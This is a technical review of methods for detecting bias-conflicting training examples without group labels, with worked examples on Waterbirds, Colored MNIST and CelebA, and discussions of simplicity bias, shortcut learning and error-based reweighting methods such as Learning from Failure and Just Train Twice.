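# Identifying bias-conflicting training examples without group labels, and the limits of embedding-based methods

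## What is a bias-conflicting example, and why look for one without group labels?

An image classifier trained on labelled photographs can learn to use anything in them that helps predict the label, even if it is irrelevant. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied instead on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals. Such a classifier does well where the tokens and the disease go together and badly elsewhere. Most training sets also contain a few examples that break the pattern, called bias-conflicting examples, such as a scan of a sick patient from a hospital where nearly everyone was well. These are valuable because they are the only training examples on which following the pattern gives the wrong answer, so researchers try to find them even when nobody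 has recorded which they are.

### Waterbirds

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds, which are all the rest. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds sit in a forest. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, give the full counts for the 4,795 training images:

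| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird's appearance is the core feature here, the one that defines the label. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data without defining it. (Some papers write "intrinsic", "real" or "causal" for core, and "bias attribute" for spurious.)

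*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of training example using a rule that relies only on the spurious feature, such as "water, therefore waterbird". An example is bias-aligned if the rule gets its label right and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong. By this definition, 184 + 56 = 240 images in Waterbirds, or 5%, are bias-conflicting. Their labels are correct, since a gull in a bamboo forest is still a gull. Every Waterbirds image belongs to one of the two categories because it has either a water or a land background. In other datasets, some examples are bias-neutral, meaning they have no feature strongly tied to any label.

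Each cell of the table is a group, a combination of a label y and a spurious feature a, and a group label is a record of which group an example belongs to. Ordinary training has no use for such records. It goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Nothing in this sum penalizes relying on the background. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, and networks tend to learn the easier feature first.

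Average accuracy therefore hides the problem, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. By the end of training, the conflicting images no longer stood out as errors, but the network had not learned enough from them to classify new ones reliably.

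The 60.0% ERM baseline varies more than later papers can make it look. The same researchers got 6.7% from ERM when they stopped training after one pass through the data, and Chakraborty and colleagues report an ERM baseline of 76.8%, so a gain in worst-group accuracy means little without the baseline it was measured against.

### Embeddings and prototypes

Many methods for finding bias-conflicting examples use embeddings. An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents an input, produced by a part of the network called the encoder. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without labels. It often does this by altering an image in two random ways, such as cropping it or shifting its colours, and training the encoder to give both versions similar embeddings.

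A prototype is a point in embedding space that represents a class or group, usually the mean of its members. It is easy to compute with labels. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) takes the mean over all images of a class and their altered views. Without labels, it uses the mean over altered views of a single image instead. The paper calls the gap between these two means a "bias", but this sense of the word is unrelated to shortcuts.

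In Waterbirds, the waterbird prototype averages the embeddings of 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 of which are on water. If the encoder represents backgrounds at all, the prototype will reflect the water as well as the birds.

### Why the group labels are missing

The problem is much easier with group labels. Sagawa and colleagues used them in group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. With settings tuned for both methods, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for training on the average loss. But it needs a group label for every training image, and these labels are usually unavailable.

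Papers most often cite the cost of group labels as the reason to work without them. Nam and colleagues point out that someone has to label the shortcut by hand, and that this person must clearly understand what the shortcut is. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2024) note that privacy can also hinder the collection of these labels, as one would expect when the shortcut is a personal trait like gender.

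A bigger budget doesn't completely solve either of these problems, and it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, remark that spurious features are sometimes hard even to notice. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) states that identifying the harmful shortcut beforehand and building a clean validation set around it is impractical in real settings.

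Some debiasing methods rely on a language model to guess the shortcut. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods, mainly on UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object placed near the car. A linear classifier trained on embeddings from an unmodified CLIP, a large model pretrained on images with text, reached 81.18% accuracy overall but 38.71% on the worst group, so large-scale pretraining had not removed the problem. Three methods that get their description of the shortcut from a language model did worse, with between 3.23% and 11.29% on the worst group. General knowledge about cars gives no hint of the second shortcut, which exists only because the dataset's makers composed the images that way. But bad guesses only partly explain the low scores. When the researchers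 supplied correct descriptions of both shortcuts, the method that had scored 3.23% rose to 17.74%, still less than half the worst-group accuracy of the linear classifier alone.

Some methods train without group labels but still use them on a validation set, to choose settings or to retrain part of the network. One is *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains a second time with more weight on the images that a first model got wrong. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for this method and 92.9% for DFR, which retrains only the last layer on a group-balanced set. The paper's own method uses no group labels at any stage and does no retraining; it raised a smaller network from 45.9% to 63.8%.

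Labeling only the validation set takes less work, since Waterbirds has just 1,199 validation images, but someone must already know that backgrounds are the issue. The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful because its makers deliberately balanced the backgrounds, so half of its images (599) are bias-conflicting. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set in a typical application would be as skewed as the training data.

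### Four recurring datasets

Colored MNIST is a synthetic dataset of coloured handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut. The version used by Nam and colleagues has 60,000 training images and ten colours, one for each digit. Between 0.5% and 5% of the images are conflicting, meaning that the digit has one of the nine other colours. At 0.5%, there are 300 conflicting images. Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler version with two colours and two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, in which 485 of the 50,000 images are conflicting.

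Corrupted CIFAR-10, also synthetic, is built the same way from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind is paired with one type of artificial damage, such as fog, snow or pixelation, and the conflicting images again make up 0.5% to 5%.

Waterbirds is best described as semi-synthetic, the term *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses. The birds and landscapes come from real photographs, but the dataset's makers combined them and chose to match bird type to background in 95% of the training images.

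CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or non-blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The dataset is natural in that nobody set the group proportions. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the 162,770 training images divide into 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

These counts make a conflicting example harder to define in CelebA than in Waterbirds. Being male strongly predicts one label, since 98% of the men are not blond, so the blond men are clearly bias-conflicting. Being female doesn't strongly predict either label. Women in CelebA are more likely than men to be blond, but three in four are not. Under the rule "woman, therefore blond", all 71,629 non-blond women would count as conflicting too, and the conflicting share would rise from 0.9% to 45%. Anyone who reports how many conflicting examples a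 method found in CelebA has to say which definition they used.

The names that papers give these classes are unreliable. Chakraborty and colleagues call Waterbirds synthetic, whereas many others call it "real-world". Kuang and colleagues point out that semi-synthetic benchmarks in general are often described this way. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) calls BFFHQ (faces, with age as the label and gender as the shortcut) and BAR (actions, with the place as the shortcut) "real-world", although it sets the share of conflicting training images by hand. The photographs in such datasets are real, but the strength of the correlation is artificial. CelebA also circulates in an altered form. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a "Biased CelebA" in which 99% of the images are bias-aligned, far from the proportions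 above.

### How to score a detector

A method flags a training example when it classifies the example as bias-conflicting. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bias-conflicting. Recall is the share of bias-conflicting examples that the method flags.

Suppose a detector flags 384 of the Waterbirds training images, and 192 of those are bias-conflicting. Its precision is 192/384, or 50%. The training set has 240 bias-conflicting images, so its recall is 192/240, or 80%. Flagging 384 images at random would catch about 19 conflicting ones, for a precision of 5%, so the detector's precision is ten times that of chance even though half its flags are wrong.

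Accuracy alone would not distinguish this detector from one that flags nothing. This detector makes 240 mistakes (192 false flags and 48 missed conflicting images). A detector that flags nothing also makes 240 mistakes, because it misses every conflicting image, so both are right on 95% of the images.

Recall can also be misleading because it pools the two conflicting groups. The 48 missed images could all be waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and then only eight of that group's 56 images would be flagged.

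Most detectors give each example a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an example is flagged. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by using all thresholds. *Deep Active Learning for Data Mining from Conflict Text Corpora* (2024), a paper from another field, describes AP as the sum, over all thresholds, of the precision at each threshold multiplied by the increase in recall since the previous one.

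AP = Σₜ (Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁) · Pₜ

If a dataset has three conflicting examples and a detector ranks them first, second and sixth, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 1/2. The average precision (AP) is the mean of these values, 0.83. A random ranking of Waterbirds would have an AP of about 0.05.

Wrongly flagging a bias-aligned image gives it more weight in the next stage of training, which strengthens the shortcut, while missing a bias-conflicting image leaves that stage with less variety to learn from. Zhao and colleagues therefore prioritize precision and set a high threshold, but they note that setting it too high lowers recall and also hurts the final model.

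### Finding the examples and using them

Finding conflicting examples is a separate task from training a better model with them. The two-step sequence has several names, including "identification then mitigation" in the survey by Ye and colleagues and "identify-emphasize" in the work of Zhao and colleagues. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), a recent example, trains a helper network for a single pass over CelebA and uses its predictions in place of the missing bias labels. A separate procedure then uses those predictions to extract a less biased part of the main network.

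Papers often merge the two tasks and report only the final model's accuracy. *Learning from Failure* produces no list of flagged images to inspect, because its method computes a weight for each image while the final model is training.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a model's accuracy can hide the quality of its flags. On a version of Waterbirds with equally large classes, they compared flags from the true records with flags from their own detector. They used each set in two ways: plain reweighting, which gives flagged images a fixed extra weight, and gradient alignment, which keeps adjusting the weight during training. Reweighting reached 86.0% accuracy on balanced test data with the true records and 82.7% with the detector's flags, while gradient alignment reached 87.9% and 86.1%. The detector's imperfect flags with the stronger training method (86.1%) therefore did about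 as well as perfect flags with the weaker one (86.0%). These figures come from the best moment in training, which can be picked only with balanced test data. At the end of training, gradient alignment with the detector's flags reached 85.5%, compared with 78.8% for reweighting with the true records.

The way to learn whether a detector works is to score its flags directly, as Zhao and colleagues do with average precision. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* also treats detection as a problem in its own right, similar to the older problem of finding mislabelled data. Tools for one problem can be used for the other, but they can also confuse the two kinds of example. A mislabelled landbird and a correctly labelled waterbird on land both contradict what the network has learned, but only the waterbird deserves extra weight.

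Flagging bias-conflicting examples can be useful even without retraining. Nam and colleagues suggest discovering unknown shortcuts by looking through the examples that are hard for a model. A few dozen correct flags may be enough for this, while retraining would need many more.

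## Is a simple feature the same thing as a spurious one?

A model's hard examples reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut made the other examples easy. Most methods that don't use group labels assume that it did. They look for the feature that a network learned first, or relies on most, and treat it as spurious. A simple feature is one that a network learns easily, but whether it is spurious depends on how it relates to the meaning of the label. The background in Waterbirds is both simple and spurious. In other datasets the simple feature defines the label, and the training data may not show which case applies.

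### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to favour simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if a line separates the two classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

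They then made images by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these images used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images had no effect on the predictions, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

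Ignoring the photographs did not lower accuracy on ordinary test data, but the bias did lower accuracy in another experiment. The inputs were vectors with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many banded features that each predicted it perfectly. Small networks scored about 95% and fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. Trained without the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

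In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a similar trade-off. They gave a small network an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one that requires an XOR computation (checking whether exactly one of two bits is on). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy one matched only 80% of the time.

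They also trained image networks on pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matched how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the embeddings of an untrained network.

These 2020 results come from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they used datasets in which the features were easy to name. The 2023 paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

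### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers generated data from two hidden features and varied the two properties independently. To make a feature more available, they amplified its signal, much as a larger object takes up more of an image. Then they compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

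shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

Some reliance on the shortcut can be optimal, so the formula subtracts that optimal amount. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, networks could still rely more on a less predictive feature if it was available enough. This bias grew with network depth and nearly disappeared in linear networks.

In their theory, a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones) relies more on the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the strength of the feature's signal and μ grows with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of about 0.84. The network therefore favors the less predictive feature once its signal is more than about 1.5 times as strong as the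 other's. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact ratio may not hold for real networks.

A ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same tendency on Waterbirds images, relying on the background more than its power to predict the label justified. Shrinking the background, cutting patches out of it and removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

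None of this shows that spurious features are usually simple. Hermann and colleagues define the shortcut as the more available and less predictive of two features, so in their work it is always the easier one. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize a link between spurious and simple features.

### Four cases

A feature can be simple or complex, and it can be spurious or core. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used stacked images that supply an example of each combination. The bottom image defines the label and the top image is spurious:

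| | Spurious | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A digit above a garment | A digit below a photograph |
| Complex | A photograph above a digit | A garment below a digit |

The study measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. This depth was found by classifying each image by its nearest neighbours in the embeddings of every layer. The average depth was 2.2 for digits, 3.9 for garments (coats and dresses) and 6.8 for photographs (planes and cars).

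The top and bottom images always agreed in training, and the researchers blanked out the top image for the test. A ResNet-18 trained with digits above garments scored 50.75%, no better than guessing. One trained with photographs above the same garments scored 98.95%, and one trained with photographs above digits scored 99.5%. Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature "benign" if it is harder to learn than the core feature and "harmful" if it is easier.

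The 99.5% result closely resembles the result of the digit-and-vehicle experiment by Shah and colleagues. In both experiments, the network learned the digit and ignored the photograph. The only important difference is that Murali and colleagues decided that the digit defines the label, so they consider this the correct outcome, while Shah and colleagues treat it as a pitfall.

Complex spurious features don't always stay benign, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show. They treat learning as compression: a network that follows a rule has to pay for describing the rule and for correcting its mistakes. For N training examples the cost, in bits, is

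cost = L + N · D

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is imperfect. A short, inaccurate rule is cheapest when N is small, and a longer, more accurate one takes over as N grows. If the longer rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

The researchers tested this on digits with two spurious features, a colour and a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. Colour was simpler than the digit's shape, so networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the training data grew. The watermarks were more complex than the shape, but when they were also more predictive, networks eventually switched from shape to watermarks with more data. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A network can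 therefore learn a complex shortcut from a large dataset that it would not learn from a smaller one of the same kind.

### From simple to spurious

Label-free methods differ in how they look for the easy feature. *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* look at which examples a first model gets wrong. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) trains a small network that can learn only trivial solutions, then gives less weight to examples this network classifies confidently. Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, attach a small classifier to an early layer and remove from the main network whatever information that classifier could use.

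Each of these procedures detects a simple or dominant feature and assumes that it is spurious, which can be wrong. Suppose the digit defines the label and the photograph above it is the shortcut. A small network will learn the digit, which is simpler, and its errors will mostly be badly written or mislabelled digits, so flagging them would not show which photographs conflict with the label.

Tiwari and Shenoy partly guard against forgetting core features by using validation accuracy to choose how much the network forgets, if at all. This helps if forgetting a core feature lowers validation accuracy. But when the validation set is as skewed as the training set, a network can lose the core feature and still score well by using the shortcut.

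### One table, two readings

Sometimes no method could tell the spurious feature from the core one, because the data are the same either way. Take 1,000 coloured digits in two classes. The shape agrees with the recorded label in 90% of cases and so does the colour, independently of each other within each class:

| | Colour agrees with label | Colour disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 810 | 90 |
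| Shape disagrees with label | 90 | 10 |

If shape defines the label, colour is the shortcut, the 100 images in the right-hand column are bias-conflicting, and the 100 images in the bottom row are mislabelled. If colour defines the label, the column and the row swap roles. They share only ten images, which are mislabelled in either case.

A detector that flags exactly the right-hand column has 100% precision and recall if shape defines the label. If colour defines it, both are 10%, the same as random flagging would achieve, and every flagged image has a wrong label. Giving these images more weight would then train the model on errors. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the proportions would stay the same.

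Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *ZIN*. They assume that the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and that the core feature's relation to the label stays the same across them while the spurious feature's relation varies. If nobody recorded which environment each example came from, then for any such dataset there is another process that produces the same distribution of inputs and labels but has different core features. Inputs and labels alone therefore can't identify the core feature, and any method that appears to identify it from them is using a further assumption.

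They also tested this on two sets of coloured digits. Shape defined the label in one and colour in the other, and the shortcut mostly pointed to the wrong label at test time. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Method | Uses environment records | Shape defines the label | Colour defines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the core feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
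| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| *Learning from Failure* | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to infer the environments, on the assumption that the classifier has learned the shortcut. Colour was the stronger predictor in both training sets, so EIIL relied on shape in both, which was right for one set and badly wrong for the other. *Learning from Failure* had the opposite problem, relying mostly on colour in both. Only IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which searches for a rule that works equally well in every recorded environment, did well on both.

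### When the labels are clean

Both readings of the 1,000 digits require 100 wrong labels. If all the labels are correct, the defining feature must agree with every one. Suppose shape defines the label and colour agrees with it 90% of the time. Then both features agree with the label on 900 images, only shape agrees on 100, and the bottom row is empty. Colour can't define the label because it contradicts 100 correct labels, so only the reading in which shape defines it is possible.

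In one of the field's most canonical cases, according to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), only the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Waterbirds is usually understood as an example of this case.

However, the argument holds only if the labels are wrong less often than the shortcut is. In the most skewed version of Colored MNIST, only 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting, so a 1% labelling error rate would produce twice as many wrong labels as conflicting examples. The argument also fails if the shortcut is perfect, as in the stacked images, because there are no conflicting examples to find.

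Ordinary training may favour a shortcut even when the labels are clean and only the correct rule fits them all. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer whose correct label is the XOR of two input bits. A third bit agrees with the label except in a small share of examples. There is no label noise, so only the XOR rule is always right. They proved that the network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. As the number of input bits grows, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the conflicting minority. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero. When the share stays fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

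### What resolves the ambiguity

A few group labels are enough to establish whether shape or colour is the shortcut, because the person who writes them has already decided that it is colour. The method then only has to extend those labels to the other images.

Knowledge of the task can do the same. Someone who knows that people labelled the digits by reading them knows that shape defines the labels. This is trivial with coloured digits but much harder with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

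Recording which environment each example came from helps because the core feature's relation to the label stays the same across environments. Suppose the 1,000 digits came in two batches of 500. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both batches, while colour agrees 95% of the time in one and 85% in the other. Colour is then the unstable feature and presumably the shortcut. If the batches are merged without recording which digits came from which, the result is exactly the table above. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes this point with a similar pair of environments and reports that two methods for inferring missing environment labels did worse than ERM.

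The environments must also differ enough. If they are too similar, recovering the core feature is statistically impossible, according to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026). If the environments weren't recorded, Lin and colleagues suggest using other information that came with the data, such as the time or place of collection, and derive conditions under which this works.

Without any such information, we can only make an assumption about the features, usually that the simpler one is spurious. For the 1,000 digits, we would then treat colour as spurious, since Hermann and Lampinen found that networks learn colour more readily than shape. This would be correct if shape defined the label.

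### How safe is the assumption about simplicity?

The assumption that simple features are spurious has some support for photographs of objects. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each feature by how late in the network a linear classifier could read it. The simple features included detectors for colours, grass and sky, and the complex ones included detectors for ears, curves and other parts of objects. Simple features also dominated early in training. If a label names an object, the object's parts are likely to be core features and the grass behind it a spurious one.

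The features that mattered most to the network's decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on, so a core feature can look simpler at the end of training than at the start.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, give a reason not to treat every simple feature as suspect. They searched for replacements for ReLU units, which produce much of a neural network's bias towards simple functions. Units that favoured more complex functions did better on several kinds of task. But on image classification, the best replacements were nearly identical to standard units, which suggests that a preference for simple solutions usually helps there.

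Simplicity also depends on the network and the data. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, but networks trained on ImageNet favour texture. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a network must tell even digits from odd ones and the position of a white patch reveals the answer. The patch is harmful only to networks that are sensitive to position.

Researchers have not settled on a measure of simplicity either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that several earlier measures work only on carefully controlled datasets. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links a spurious feature's simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance, roughly how much it varies in its main direction. Marty and colleagues measure complexity in bits, by adding up the extra errors a network makes while learning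 the feature. This requires a dataset in which every other feature has been shuffled, so someone must already know what the features are. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Even with a better measure of complexity, researchers could not use it to determine which feature defines the label.

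The usual benchmarks make it look safer than it is to assume that a simple feature is spurious. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that the spurious features in these benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. They built artificial datasets in which they could control this gap, and used them to test *Just Train Twice* and a related method, SPARE. Both methods identified the bias-conflicting examples well when the spurious feature was much simpler than the core feature.

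On harder datasets, where the network learned both features at the same time, the flags were poor. Qiu and colleagues scored them by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly flagged examples by the number of examples that are flagged, bias-conflicting, or both. The best score was below 0.5. For comparison, the imaginary Waterbirds detector with 50% precision and 80% recall would score 0.44. Giving the flagged examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy on these datasets.

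## How do a classifier's own errors point to these examples?

When the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature, a network early in training gets most bias-aligned examples right and most bias-conflicting ones wrong, so its mistakes are a rough list of the conflicting examples. Flagging these mistakes became the standard approach around 2020, and it is the baseline for embedding-based methods.

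### Two losses that separate early

Nam and colleagues got the idea for *Learning from Failure* by comparing two tasks on a version of Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images. A network trained to name the digits reached 50.34% accuracy on test data in which colour and digit were unrelated, while one trained without the colour-digit correlation reached 96.41%. When colour was the label and the digit was the shortcut, the network scored 99.97%, even though the correlation was just as strong.

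The training losses differed too. With colour as the shortcut, the loss on aligned images soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and started to fall only when the network had nearly fitted the aligned ones. With the roles swapped, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. Errors would not have revealed the conflicting images in that case, but the shortcut also did no harm.

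*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs quickly learned which source each scan came from, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning the disease.

*Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to be as biased as possible, so it uses generalised cross-entropy (GCE) as its loss:

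GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The effect of q is easiest to see in the gradient, which determines how much each example changes the network:

gradient of GCE = p^q · gradient of cross-entropy

With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual effect and an example at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Aligned examples reach a high p first, so the network trains mostly on them and falls further behind on the conflicting ones.

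The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), with a weight on each example:

weight = CE of biased network / (CE of biased network + CE of second network)

A conflicting image with a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the second network gets a weight of 0.75. An aligned image with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 gets a weight of 0.1. When only 0.5% of the Colored MNIST training images were conflicting, this weighting raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.34% to 63.39%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same share of conflicting images, it raised accuracy from 17.93% to 31.66%.

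### A fixed list of errors

*Just Train Twice* replaced these shifting weights with a fixed list. It trains an ordinary network for T steps, collects every training example the network misclassifies (the error set), and then trains a new network that sees each example in the error set λ times per pass and every other example once.

The method depends heavily on T. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) points out that the error set approaches the whole training set if T is too small and the empty set if T is too large. The fully trained Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues had perfect training accuracy, so it would have flagged no examples.

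In the original experiments, which used group-labelled validation data to choose T and λ, worst-group accuracy was on average 16.2 points higher than with ERM across two image and two text datasets. This closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

Without those labels, the gain can disappear. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, chose the settings by ordinary validation accuracy instead. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* then scored 44.50% on the worst group, while ERM scored 44.86%. Some of the settings they tried did about 1.36 times as well, but ordinary validation accuracy did not select them. Finding a stopping point without group labels is a separate problem.

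### When the network memorises the exceptions

T matters because large networks eventually memorise the conflicting examples, after which the loss on them looks like the loss on everything else. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, measured how much this costs. They scored each training image by 1 − p, so that a low probability for the recorded label gives a high score, and compared several ways of training the model that does the scoring. The table gives average precision in percent on a Colored MNIST with 2% conflicting images and on Biased CelebA, which has 1%:

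| Scoring model | Colored MNIST | Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| GCE, as in *Learning from Failure* | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Early stopping, as in *Just Train Twice* | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training, scores averaged over epochs | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| GCE, scores averaged over epochs | 89.3 | 52.1 |
| Confident examples only, averaged | 95.0 | 61.5 |
| The same with two models (ECS) | 98.8 | 67.6 |

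An epoch is one pass through the training data. Averaging the scores over all epochs removes the need to pick the right epoch, and on Colored MNIST it more than doubled the average precision of GCE.

The last row is the authors' own method, effective bias-conflicting scoring (ECS). It adds a rule called peer-picking, which uses two networks that differ only in their random starting point. At each step the rule compares p with a threshold in both networks:

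- If both are confident about an example, it is probably aligned, and both train on it.
- If neither is confident, it may be conflicting, and both skip it.
- If only one is confident, that network has probably memorised the example, so it takes a training step in the opposite direction to forget it.

ECS needs a confidence threshold instead of a stopping point. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the two-class datasets. Recall falls if the threshold is too low, because the networks also learn the conflicting examples, and precision falls if it is too high, because they skip difficult aligned examples.

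They then flagged every image with an average score of at least 0.8:

| Dataset | Conflicting share | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 99.5 | 70.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 99.6 | 92.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.3 | 92.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 76.0 | 94.8 |
| Waterbirds, equal classes | 5% | 77.7 | 65.2 |
| Biased CelebA | 1% | 79.1 | 50.0 |

Detection is nearly perfect on the coloured digits and clearly worse on photographs of birds and faces. Half of the conflicting faces go unflagged.

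High precision is not enough when recall is very low. With a stricter cutoff, the flags from the ordinary Colored MNIST model had 90.9% precision but only 0.8% recall, so they caught about ten of the roughly 1,200 bias-conflicting images. Training with gradient alignment on those flags gave 49.2% accuracy, well below the 73.6% of a network trained with no correction. The same training method reached 89.5% with the ECS flags.

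### Removing what the network has learned

ECS keeps the easy examples in training and holds back the rest. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the easy examples as the network learns them, in order to find several shortcuts in one dataset. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass in daylight and most camels in a desert at night. A network first separates the two classes by the ground. If the images it has learned this way are removed, it learns to use the lighting, and only after that the animals.

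Sebra turns this into a ranking. In each epoch, it permanently removes the remaining examples whose p is above a threshold and adds them to the end of a list. It weights the examples still in training by a power of p, as in GCE, so those with a higher p get more weight. The list should run from the examples with the most spurious features to those with the fewest.

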